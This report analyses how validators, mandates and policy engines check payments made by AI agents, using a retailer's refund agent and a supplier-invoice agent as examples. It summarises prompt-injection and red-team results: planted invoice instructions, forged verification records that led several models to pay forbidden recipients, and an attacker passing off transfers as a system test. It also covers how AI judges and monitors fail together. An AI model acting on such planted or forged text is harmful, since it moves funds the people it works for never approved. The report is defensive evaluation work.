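Now suppose the user wants running shoes for at most $120 and does not want to wait while the agent looks for them. The user approves two open mandates on the trusted surface and then leaves. The checkout mandate describes the shoes and lists the acceptable shops, and the payment mandate sets the budget and specifies the card. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

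When the agent finds a pair of shoes for $112, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider and the open and closed checkout mandates to the merchant. Each recipient must check the closed mandate against the constraints in the open one. If the shoes cost $130, the credential provider must withhold the token and return a signed error.

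When the user is absent, the cryptography is nearly as strong, but the human check is weaker. A user who is present sees the actual shoes and the price, while an absent user relies on a few constraints and leaves everything else to the agent. If the constraints don't mention returns, the agent may buy a non-returnable pair, and every signature will still be valid. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the agent chose well, since someone may have misled it before it signed.

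Two of the rules for purchases without the user also depend on the agent's cooperation. The first is that the agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, which is meant to stop it from buying several baskets on one authorisation. The specification makes this a duty of the agent, which it also treats as a possible attacker, so the rule is a hard limit only if the verifiers enforce it too. Aviv and colleagues include this enforcement in their security requirements, under which verifiers should reject replayed mandates and let one open mandate cover several purchases only if its terms and cumulative budget allow that. The second rule is that the agent works out which constraints apply to a purchase and discloses only those, to protect the user's privacy. The agent therefore controls some of the evidence the verifiers use to make their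 decision.

AP2 adds its own checks without changing what the card network and the issuing bank do. It is hard to judge how much these checks add in practice, because Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own. AP2 also has no mandate for refunds, so the retailer could use it to check other people's shopping agents but not its own refund agent.

### SAFR: a checkpoint that asks for reasons

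AP2 is for shopping. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper of 3 July 2026, describes a broader design that covers trades, credit approvals and insurance claims as well as payments. The Monetary Authority of Singapore worked on it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. The white paper is not binding, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reported, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that it does not anticipate future rules.

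In SAFR, every action an agent proposes comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use it. The agent's identity must first match an entry in a register. A controls repository then supplies the applicable rules from the institution's policies, regulation, product terms and the user's mandate. A disposition engine evaluates the action against those rules, and a tamper-evident audit log records the decision.

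The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring. A bank that reports how many payments its checkpoint "caught" should therefore say how many were only observed, because those payments still went through.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), which promotes a company that sells monitoring software, gives more detail from the white paper. The engine weighs how reversible and how unusual an action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, and how sensitive it is for regulators. Generic controls, such as authorisation and exposure limits, give a definite yes or no, while controls specific to AI, such as a judgement of how good the agent's evidence is, are often probabilistic.

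For the missing parcel, the envelope might contain the proposed $40 refund, the customer's complaint and the carrier's tracking status. If the status is "delivered", a rule could send the case to a person. An ordinary gateway has no field for the complaint or the tracking status, so SAFR comes closer than the other validators to testing whether a payment is justified. Its weakness is that the agent may write the envelope. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could produce a false but internally consistent record.

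According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can install the checkpoint by building the agent to produce a governance record before each action, or by placing a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its outgoing calls. The gateway has the advantage of receiving the actual request, but it probably gets less information about the reasons for it unless the agent supplies them.

A checkpoint cannot make up for bad rules. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a related design that keeps an agent's reasoning apart from its authority to act. It notes that a verifier can reject an out-of-date policy, but the institution remains responsible for the policy's quality. Outsiders may be unable to judge that quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when an institution relies on a runtime control alone, no outside party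 can inspect the limits it enforces. The paper proposes that institutions publish a profile of what each agent may do and how well they have tested those limits.

### Is the payment well formed, authorised, within limits and justified?

We can compare these validators by which of four questions they answer. The table applies the questions to the $40 refund and to an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

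| Question | Refund for a missing parcel | Payment of a supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request well formed? | The charge identifier is real and the amount is a positive number | The account number is valid and the currency is right |
| Is it authorised? | The agent may issue refunds, and this one goes to the original card | The agent may pay invoices, and this supplier is on the approved list |
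| Is it within limits? | It is no more than the original charge, and both caps allow it | It is no more than the purchase order, and the day's total allows it |
| Is it justified? | The parcel really did go missing | The goods arrived, and the bank account really is the supplier's |

A machine can settle the first three questions by comparing the request with a record or a number. Whether the refund is justified depends on what happened to the parcel, and the payment system has no record of that. The gateway can confirm that a $40 refund matches a $40 charge on the same card, but the charge, card and amount are the same whether or not the customer is lying about the parcel.

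"Authorised" can also mean more than one thing. For a gateway, it means that the request came with a valid credential. For AP2, it means that the purchase fits the constraints the user signed. The user may take it to mean "this is what I asked for", which neither the gateway nor AP2 can fully test. An organisation that tells its risk committee that all payments are "authorised" should say which of these it has checked.

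The gap matters because agents make poor choices within the rules. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a suitable television or declining to buy if none was suitable, and the models failed 42.8% of runs. An unsuitable television may still be within budget and come from an approved shop.

Some validators can help answer part of the last question because they have an independent source of facts. Accountants have long used a "three-way match", in which a company pays an invoice only if it agrees with both the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The warehouse record is independent evidence that the payment is justified, because neither the supplier nor the paying agent produced it. The retailer could similarly use the carrier's tracking data to catch some false claims, although a parcel can disappear from a doorstep after a driver has correctly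 marked it as delivered.

### Supplier invoices, where the payee is the danger

The gateway protects the destination of a refund well because the original sale already fixed it. The bank details for an invoice payment come instead from a document or a supplier file, and a fraudster who changes them can take the whole payment. Invoice payments are also usually larger. A single invoice may be for $50,000, so the company can't impose a $200 cap without stopping the work.

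In business email compromise, a fraud older than AI, a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague and asks for payment to a new account. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF and not an adopted standard, describes the same pattern with AI agents. An attacker plants instructions in an invoice that the accounts-payable agent is allowed to read. The agent is authorized to pay and uses a legitimate channel, but the payment it requests isn't the one the company approved.

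Banks in some countries now check the payee's name. Britain introduced its Confirmation of Payee service in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. The payer can usually go ahead regardless, so the check is only a warning. A person might pause at a "close match", but an agent's response depends on its instructions and reasoning. To turn the warning into a validator, the company has to make its policy engine block every payment without a full match, which will sometimes delay payment to an honest supplier with an abbreviated name.

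Even a full match proves only that the name belongs to the account. If the false invoice gives the fraudster's own company name and account, the two will match. A list of approved suppliers and accounts that the agent can't edit protects better, with a rule that staff confirm any change by calling a number already on file. The list gives little protection if the same agent reads the email, updates the supplier file and sends the payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

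Both companies could fairly say that "a validator checks every payment" and still have very different levels of protection. Checks on the amount and the original charge give the retailer a lot of protection. A company that pays suppliers needs a check on the payee. Without one, its other limits mainly determine how much a fraudster can take at a time.

### What a company can undo, and who pays

If a bad payment gets past every check, the remaining option is to try to reverse it. Card purchases are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a charge, often for up to about 120 days, and the issuing bank may take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback, which the merchant can contest with evidence. Chargebacks are mainly for fraud, missing goods and goods that differ from their description. They help much less when an agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

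A signed mandate may weaken the cardholder's case in a dispute. AP2's specification describes mandates and receipts as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", meaning that the parties cannot plausibly deny what they signed. The signed record helps a user whose agent ignored a signed limit, but it helps the merchant if the agent made a foolish purchase within the limits. The specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

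The retailer has no equivalent of a chargeback for a mistaken refund. It may be able to cancel the refund in the first few hours, before the gateway has passed it on. After that it has to ask the customer to pay again, and a customer who lied about the parcel is unlikely to agree. Bank transfers can be even harder to reverse. An instant payment or wire transfer is generally final once the recipient's bank has accepted it, and a recall works only if that bank cooperates and the money is still in the account. Transfers of stablecoins and other digital currencies are also hard to reverse, although some issuers can freeze funds.

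When nobody can recover the money, law and contracts determine who bears the loss. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small firms whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, normally up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme does not cover mid-sized retailers. In the United States, federal law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transactions, but the CBA, a trade group for consumer banks, warns that the limit may not apply if a consumer has given payment credentials to an agent, so the consumer may be liable for the agent's mistakes. According to Goh, Chia asked who bears responsibility if agents go beyond their instructions.

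Recovering money and shifting a loss are easy to confuse in a risk assessment. If a bank recalls $50,000 from a fraudster's account before the fraudster withdraws it, the fraud has cost almost nothing. If the fraudster has already spent the money and an insurer reimburses the company, the insurer bears the $50,000 loss instead. A chargeback can also shift a loss. If a thief gets an agent to order a $400 television on someone else's card, a chargeback returns the $400 to the cardholder, but the merchant has lost the television and probably has to pay a fee.

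Liability rules can still reduce losses over time if banks that have to pay for fraud respond by building better checks. But an organisation that cites a chargeback right or an insurance policy to support a lower tier has shown only that it will lose less money itself. The agent is still as likely to make a bad payment, and the loss may fall on one of the organisation's own customers.

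## How much risk can a validator take out?

Three numbers determine how many bad payments get past a validator:

bad payments executed = requests × share that are bad × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of bad requests that the validator lets through. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of the refund agent's 100,000 requests a year are bad, and that the gateway and the caps together miss 5% of those. Then 50 of the 1,000 bad requests go through. At the average of $40 each, the retailer loses $2,000 a year, compared with $40,000 if nothing checked the refunds.

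On these numbers, the validator removes 95% of the loss from bad refunds. That would be a good reason to lower a tier if the 5% miss rate is right, which is hard to know.

### The miss rate depends on the agent's errors

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits expected harm in a similar way. It multiplies the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure still causes harm after the controls act, and the size of that harm. The effect of controls is counted in the second factor, and measuring it requires "challenge tests conditional on failure". For the retailer, that means collecting refund requests that this agent made wrongly and counting how many the gateway would pay.

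A payment company's fraud statistics don't show how many of the agent's bad requests its gateway will miss. A system that stops 95% of purchases on stolen cards is good at detecting theft, but the agent makes different mistakes. If 600 of its 1,000 bad requests exceed the original charge or go to the wrong card, the gateway refuses them. If the other 400 are ordinary refunds to customers who lied about a parcel, the gateway pays them all, so its miss rate is 40%. The 5% miss rate in the earlier example therefore rests on the strong assumption that at most 50 of the 1,000 bad requests look like normal refunds.

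The miss rate also changes when the agent changes. If a new version of the agent stops requesting oversized refunds, only the 400 false claims remain, and the gateway pays every one. Its miss rate rises from 40% to 100%, although the gateway is the same and the retailer loses as much as before.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 fixed rules on actions that agents might propose, such as deleting data or changing cloud settings. On two sets of cases that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules, the layer missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked. On a third set, mostly from areas the rules did not target, it missed 52.9%, even though nobody was trying to evade the rules.

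### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical plants and fuel depots face the same problem and often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which companies developed during the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on the method in 2001. An analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it will occur, and multiplies that frequency by each protection's probability of failing when needed. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years and the automatic shut-off fails one time in ten, the analyst expects a spill once in a hundred years. The company then compares that frequency with its target and decides whether it needs another layer of protection.

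CCPS allows a safeguard into the multiplication only if it is an "independent protection layer", a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of what started it and of what any other layer does. It lists seven attributes such a layer should have: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains that access security means making unauthorised changes less likely, and management of change means reviewing and approving modifications before anyone makes them. A payment cap that any administrator can raise without review would lack both attributes.

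*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, reduces the requirements to three: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is only part of a layer, because someone or something still has to close the valve. By the same standard, a fraud score that appears on a dashboard after a refund has been paid earns no credit for preventing that refund.

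The simplest form of LOPA also gives no separate credit to a layer that shares a component with another layer or with the initiating event. If the tank overfills because its gauge is stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge does not count. More detailed versions accept "sufficient" independence, but the analyst has to examine how each part could fail.

The British guidance gives little credit for a single ordinary layer of protection. It allows a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for automatic protection that does not comply with the relevant safety standard, and the same for an operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system. A larger factor requires a compliant system with a matching reliability rating. A factor of 10 corresponds to a miss rate of 10%, so the retailer's 5% assumes twice the risk reduction that the guidance allows for an ordinary layer. At 10%, 100 bad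 refunds a year would go through.

Credits multiply when layers are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* uses the same arithmetic for AI safety techniques: two that each fail with probability 0.1 fail together with probability 0.01. The retailer might be tempted to claim a factor of 10 each for the gateway, the $200 cap and the $15,000 daily cap, or 1,000 in all. LOPA would not allow it, for two reasons. Both caps run in the same policy engine, so they share a component and can earn only one credit between them. And the credit depends on the scenario:

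| What the agent does | Checks that would stop it | Most credit, at 10 per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $400 on a $40 shirt | Gateway, $200 cap | 100 |
| Refunds $60 on a $40 shirt | Gateway | 10 |
| Refunds $40 for a parcel that did arrive | None | 1 (no reduction) |

The last row is the one a tier decision can easily overlook, because an average over all three scenarios still looks respectable.

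Experience in the fuel industry suggests that people get these credits wrong even when the rules are clear. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted to Britain's safety regulator. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. Analysts usually gave the tank gauging equipment and the operators' response to alarms a failure probability of 0.1, taken from a table in a standard, without evidence from their own site. One analysis counted the failure of a tank gauge as a cause of the accident and then claimed credit for an alarm that depended on that gauge. Only one of the 15 tested how its conclusion would change with different assumptions. The reviewers took the documents at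 face value and did not visit the sites, so some layers may have been better than their paperwork, but a risk committee that approves a tier usually has only paperwork too.

### Correcting for shared causes

Refusing all credit to a layer with any shared component is simple but crude. A gateway that shares one data source with the agent may still stop many of the agent's errors. The miss rate can be corrected instead:

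miss rate = b + (1 − b)m

Here b is the share of bad requests whose cause also defeats the validator, and m is the share of the remaining bad requests that the validator misses. For example, if the order record wrongly lists a $40 shirt at $90, the agent requests a $90 refund and the gateway approves it because it checks the request against the same record.

If b is 20% and m is still 5%, 200 of the 1,000 bad requests pass because of a shared cause. Another 40 pass, which is 5% of the remaining 800. The total is 240, a miss rate of 24%. At $40 each, the annual loss is $9,600 instead of $2,000.

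The formula comes from the beta-factor model in reliability engineering. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most commonly used approach to shared causes across industries. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes the other components fail. Engineers rarely have enough data to measure beta, so they often estimate it with checklists. The checklist in the functional safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist goes as high as 30% for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC 61508 checklist seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained.

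Nobody has a comparable checklist for payment agents, but one paper gives a rough estimate of beta for AI systems that check other AI systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. Assuming that each judge misses 10% of faults, it calculates a beta of about 46%. The paper calls this figure indicative, since the judges were scoring text, not auditing, and it is the highest value consistent with the finding. It would be unfair to apply the figure to a gateway that runs on fixed rules, but it is more relevant if the validator is a second language model that reads and approves the agent's reasons.

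| Share with a common cause (b) | Miss rate, if m = 5% | Bad refunds paid per year | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 50 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 9.75% | about 98 | $3,900 |
| 20% | 24% | 240 | $9,600 |
| 46% | 48.7% | 487 | $19,480 |

When b is large, reducing m helps little. With b at 20%, halving m to 2.5% reduces the number of bad refunds from 240 to 220, while halving b reduces it to 145. If the retailer adds a second gateway that is as good as the first and makes its other errors independently, but reads the same faulty records, the number falls only to 202. More gateways of that kind would bring it closer to 200 but never below. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove the same result for panels of AI reviewers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics (2026)*, on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, applies it to physical barriers: when two barriers are each reliable, even a small common cause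 can account for most of the cases in which both fail.

Yang's experiment gives some idea of which controls fail together. Four language models judged the same proposed actions as the rule layer, including 560 that should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560, or about 10%. They missed 29 of the same actions, so the second judge missed 49% of those that got past the first. The rule layer missed 13% overall and 7 of the first judge's 59, or 12%, so it did about as well on that judge's failures as on everything else.

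This result is encouraging for fixed-rule gateways, but the experiment compared two checks with each other, not an agent with its gateway. Yang also concludes only that the data showed no link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, not that the errors were independent. Some cases may be hard for every system. In a classic software experiment described by Ghanem and Al-Bander, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written separately to one specification failed together much more often than chance would predict. A recent repeat with AI coding agents, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)*, also found substantial shared failures.

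Improving a validator's score on its own tests may not make the combined controls more effective either. When Yang added a pack of cloud security rules to the rule layer, the layer's miss rate fell by 20%. But the rule layer and any three of the judges together stopped exactly the same cases as before, because the judges already caught nearly everything the pack added and the few exceptions made no difference. A retailer could likewise pay for a better fraud filter that stops only the bad refunds its other checks already catch.

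### Catch rates and hard limits

A 95% catch rate is an average over the bad requests that happen to arise, so it means much less against someone who is looking for the other 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, a fraudster would have a better than even chance of getting at least one request through after 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 59. A gateway with fixed rules will also keep accepting any type of request it accepts today, so once a fraudster finds one that always passes, they can repeat it without being caught.

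A hard cap limits losses even if every bad request looks legitimate. The $15,000 daily cap applies to honest and fraudulent refunds alike, so if the retailer discovers the fraud within five days, it can lose at most $75,000, provided the cap counts every refund.

The bound depends as much on detecting the problem within five days as on the daily cap. If detection takes 30 days, the bound is $450,000. Without detection, it reaches nearly $5.5 million over a year, which is more than the $4 million that the agent refunds in a normal year, so the daily cap alone limits very little.

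The retailer would notice fast theft sooner than slow theft. A fraudster who takes the full $15,000 in a day leaves nothing for genuine customers, who will soon complain. But about $4,000 of the cap goes unused on a normal day, so a fraudster who takes $3,500 a day would rarely cause the total to reach the cap and could collect almost $1.3 million in a year. The retailer therefore needs to test its assumption that it would notice within five days against both kinds of theft.

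A cap on each payment does little to limit total losses without a daily cap. With only the $200 limit, a thousand $200 refunds would cost $200,000, but with the daily cap the policy engine refuses the 76th. Similarly, if a company requires approval only for invoices above $10,000, a fraudster could avoid it by dividing one $50,000 bill into six smaller ones.

Refund limits for each customer could help against slow theft. The gateway's rules already mean that a thief needs real purchases to refund. If the policy engine also limited each customer to $300 a month in refunds, stealing $15,000 a month would require at least 50 customer accounts. Some honest customers who return expensive items would also hit the limit, and staff would have to handle those cases.

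The retailer's expected loss from the agent is $9,600 a year if b is 20%, and its worst case is $75,000 for one fraud that it finds in five days. The annual figure is useful for budgeting, but I expect the worst case to matter more for a tier, since tiers exist largely because of rare, serious failures.

### How little a clean test record proves

Suppose the retailer sends n bad requests through the system and the validator stops them all. If the requests are independent tests and the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. So if the validator stops all 300 bad requests, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

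The general rule is that after n trials with no misses, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for n above 30. A surgeon with 60 operations and no disasters has shown only that the risk is probably below 5%. For the retailer:

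| Clean trials with bad requests | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If the validator misses even one request, the retailer needs about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% bound.

A validator's miss rate has to be measured on bad requests. A vendor's claim of a million payments without a known error does not establish that rate, because good payments do not test whether the validator can stop bad ones. The refund agent makes about 8,300 requests in a month, of which perhaps 83 are bad. If someone investigated every refund and found no misses, that month would put an upper bound of about 3.6% on the miss rate. Without that investigation, the record will look clean whatever the miss rate is, because a bad refund that nobody noticed looks the same in the log as a good one.

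The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials reword the same lie about a missing parcel, they test roughly one weakness. The trials should also reflect the agent's actual errors. If 40% of its bad requests are ordinary refunds for false claims, a test made up entirely of oversized refunds will overstate how many bad requests the validator catches.

Shared causes are particularly easy to leave out of tests. A tester who types bad refunds directly into the gateway measures only m, because no faulty record has misled both systems. To include b, the tester has to put the wrong price into the order record, then let the agent read it and make its own request. Without such tests, b remains a guess. Three hundred clean trials at the gateway might justify lowering m from 5% to 1%, but if b is 20%, bad refunds fall only from 240 to 208.

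### Calculations that could support a lower tier

The strongest calculation is the worst-case loss, because it does not depend on how many errors the agent makes or how well the gateway detects them. The retailer multiplies the daily cap by the number of days to detection, and uses drills with both fast and slow theft to show that its staff detect the theft in time. If the company would barely notice a loss of that size, it can fairly argue that refund errors alone do not require top-tier scrutiny.

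The expected loss can add to that case if it uses a miss rate measured on the agent's own errors, takes the upper bound of that rate instead of the observed value, and includes a cautious value for b. Under the British fuel storage guidance, analysts should test how sensitive their results are to each assumption and record enough detail for an outsider to follow the reasoning. A sensible test for the retailer would be to raise b until the conclusion changes. If the lower tier is justified when b is 5% but not when it is 20%, the decision depends on the value of b, which nobody has measured.

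Giving each check a risk-reduction factor of 10 and multiplying the factors is weak support for a lower risk tier unless the retailer has first established which checks are independent and which scenarios they stop.

These calculations cover only harm that involves a payment. The agent can also send one customer's address to another, overwrite an order history, or give bad advice about a faulty heater. A regulator could fine the retailer for any of these.

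A validator can also harm customers by refusing refunds they are owed. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the 99,000 good requests, 990 customers a year have to argue for their money. A gateway that refused everything would have a miss rate of zero, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report their false alarms alongside their detection rates.

Suppose the agent also has a 1% chance each year of causing a data leak that costs the retailer $2 million, for an expected cost of $20,000 a year. Without a validator, bad refunds add $40,000, for a total of $60,000. With the validator and b at 20%, bad refunds cost $9,600 and the total is $29,600. The validator removes 76% of the loss from refunds but only about half of the total, because even a perfect validator would not reduce the expected cost of a leak. These figures also leave out the harm a leak does to customers.

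## What has been measured when payment agents run behind a validator?

The miss rates in the refund example are invented, and few measurements exist to replace them. Most published tests of AI agents measure how often an attacker can make the agent misbehave, not whether a downstream system would have stopped the payment. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested both by running the same attacks with and without a policy engine behind the agent.

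### 4,371 attacks on a simulated bank

In March 2026, Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, opened a simulated bank to the public and offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could persuade the bank's AI agent to make payments that its policy forbade. Participants wrote 4,371 usable attacks, nearly all of them within a week. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some replays used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole series. Any payment the model requested went ahead in one set-up, while in the other a policy engine with fixed rules checked each request first. About 226,000 runs finished.

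The bank had five levels with different payment policies, and Uchibeke replayed each attack only at the level it was written for.

| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Runs with a payment request, no engine | Requests the engine refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, up to $50,000 | 10.9% | 16 of 1,928 |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% | 106 of 683 |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% | 2 of 6 |
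| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% | 79 of 24,951 |
| 5 | Nobody | 25.3% | 9,385 of 9,385 |

Levels 2 to 4 are the most informative, because their policies allow some payments and forbid others. Without the engine, the agent paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the engine, it did so in none of 69,297. The agent still made a payment in 25,370 of the runs with the engine, so the engine was not blocking every payment.

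Some models did not complete every run, so the two groups differ slightly. Uchibeke therefore also compared the 68,970 cases in which the same model received the same attack in the same form under both set-ups. The agent made 105 forbidden payments without the engine and none with it. It requested payments about equally often, in 25,362 runs without the engine and 25,420 with it.

Forbidden payments were rare even without the engine, at 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 models never made one. Uchibeke argues that a retailer still needs to do more than choose a good model, partly because the models that were most cautious at Level 1 were not reliably the ones that avoided forbidden payments at the other levels. In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker had forged a record saying that the recipient had already passed a check. Seven of the models acted on this forgery. The engine compared the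 actual recipient with its list, regardless of the conversation.

### Why the bound is 0.38%

The 69,297 runs behind the engine are too closely related for the 3/n rule, which assumes independent tests and would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.004%. One attack replayed on 14 models in two forms produces up to 28 runs, and participants often wrote several versions of one idea in the same session. The 140 forbidden payments made without the engine all came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and a single session produced 67 of them.

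Uchibeke therefore treats the session as the unit. With 790 sessions and no failures, the upper bound is 3/790, or 0.38%.

Without the engine, 3.0% of sessions led to at least one forbidden payment, and with it the rate is probably below 0.38%. The data therefore support a reduction of roughly eightfold or more. The real reduction may be much larger, but 790 sessions are too few to show it. The 0.38% is not comparable with the 0.18% failure rate without the engine, because that rate is a share of runs, not sessions. The bound applies only to attackers like these, who were competing for modest prizes, and not to a criminal group with months to prepare.

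The zero is also less surprising than it looks. The engine refuses a payment if the recipient is not on the list, and Uchibeke counts a failure if money reaches someone who is not on the list. These conditions are the same, so a failure could only have come from a bug or a payment that bypassed the engine. The experiment is good evidence that this software followed its rules under heavy use, but much weaker evidence that the rules cover the payments that would do harm.

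Results from the live event are even harder to interpret. In Uchibeke's companion paper, *Before the Tool Call* (2026), participants succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at Level 1 and in none of 879 at Level 5. However, the Level 1 agent could pay anyone, while the Level 5 agent could pay no one. Blocking all payments prevents this kind of theft, but it also prevents refunds. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups of attackers may have differed.

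### The limits of APort Vault

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the engine, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and describes some safeguards against it. Uchibeke registered the analysis plan before the runs finished, took the main result from records of executed payments, and published the data and the scoring code. An outsider can recompute the zero from that data, but cannot check the engine's reasons for each refusal because the public files omit them.

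The bank was a simulation with one payment tool and no real money. A company's agent may have several tools that can give money away, and its gateway may time out or receive the same request twice. Each model attempted each attack only once in each form and set-up, so the results do not show how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts.

Uchibeke notes that such engines fail if the policy is wrong, if it grants too much, or if someone can bypass the check. The benchmark tested none of these failures, because its policy was correct and every payment request passed through the engine. If the approved list had contained a fraudster's account, the engine would have allowed payments to it, and the benchmark would have recorded them as permitted. Uchibeke also acknowledges that the first version of the engine's specification evaluates each call separately, so it could miss a series of small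 transfers that together exceed a limit like the retailer's daily cap.

The engine allowed 99.3% of the requests it evaluated at Levels 2 to 4. Every request in the benchmark came from an attack, so this figure does not show how often the engine would wrongly refuse a legitimate payment.

Nobody judged whether the permitted payments were justified either, which matters most at Level 4. Without the engine, 79.4% of runs at that level contained a payment request. The rate was similar across models, ranging from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash when they saw only the attacker's last message. Of the 1,293 attacks at this level, 809 led all 14 models to request a payment. Nearly all the requests named the approved recipient, and the agent was instructed to process documented transfers to that recipient, so a request was not necessarily an error. But the engine allowed 99.7%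 of the requests, and each one followed a message from someone trying to beat the bank.

The attackers gained nothing from these payments, because the approved recipient was the bank's own address. The refund agent is in a worse position, because its approved recipient is the customer, who may be lying. The benchmark's result of zero is therefore relevant to the retailer's rule against paying a different card. False claims about missing parcels are more like the payments that the engine permitted at Level 4.

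### Fixed rules and AI reviewers

Uchibeke also had two other models read the record of each run and judge whether a violation had occurred. Grok 4.6 identified 99.1% of the violations that the payment records confirmed, with three false alarms. Mistral Medium 3.5 identified 64.4%, with 139 false alarms, so an organisation that used it as its only reviewer would have missed more than a third of the confirmed violations.

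These percentages are weak evidence of how well an AI reviewer spots a forbidden recipient. Mistral missed 3,356 cases, which implies a total of about 9,400. At most 140 of those can be forbidden payments at Levels 2 to 4, so most of the rest must come from Level 5, where any payment counted, and Level 1, where the scoring also recorded every payment even though the policy allowed it. Much of the test probably measured only whether the reviewer noticed that a payment had gone through. Uchibeke planned to check the two judges against human labels for about 300 runs, but did not finish this before publication.

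The result does support using fixed rules for questions that a list or a number can settle. The engine needed only the recipient's address, while the reviewers had to work out what had happened from a long and often deceptive conversation. The engine also added little delay, typically 53 milliseconds per decision in the companion paper, whereas the two judges used almost half of all the tokens in the replay experiment.

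In Yang's experiment on a wider range of actions, however, two of the AI judges missed slightly fewer bad actions than the rule layer did. An AI reviewer can also consider whether a customer's story about a parcel is plausible, which a list of approved cards cannot do, but APort Vault has no data on how well it would judge this. The gap between Grok and Mistral suggests that a company should test the particular model it plans to use, because "an AI reviews every payment" could describe either of them.

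### Smaller experiments

*APEX* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which agents paid for access to online services. Adding a policy layer reduced total spending from $550 to $400, and the layer blocked all 20 attempts to reuse an old payment. In the normal scenario, with no attack, the budget ran out after ten requests and the layer refused the remaining ten. The cap worked as intended, but an organisation that reported only the $150 reduction would count refused ordinary purchases as a benefit.

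Uchibeke also cites a test of PCAS, a system from Palumbo and colleagues that enforces written policies on agents. PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models. This result independently supports putting fixed rules outside the model, though it covers policies in general, not payments.

Security benchmarks for agents mostly examine the step before the validator. AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, measures how often instructions planted in the text an agent reads redirect it. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, gives two cases that show how uneven an agent's own judgement can be. In one, an agent refused a loan of 1.5 million yuan to a customer who earned 15,000 yuan a month, although the attacker posed as a colleague. In the other, an attacker described suspicious transfers as a system test, and the attack succeeded. Two chosen cases cannot give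 a failure rate, but the second shows that an agent may know a rule and still accept an excuse for ignoring it.

### How much fraud banks stop

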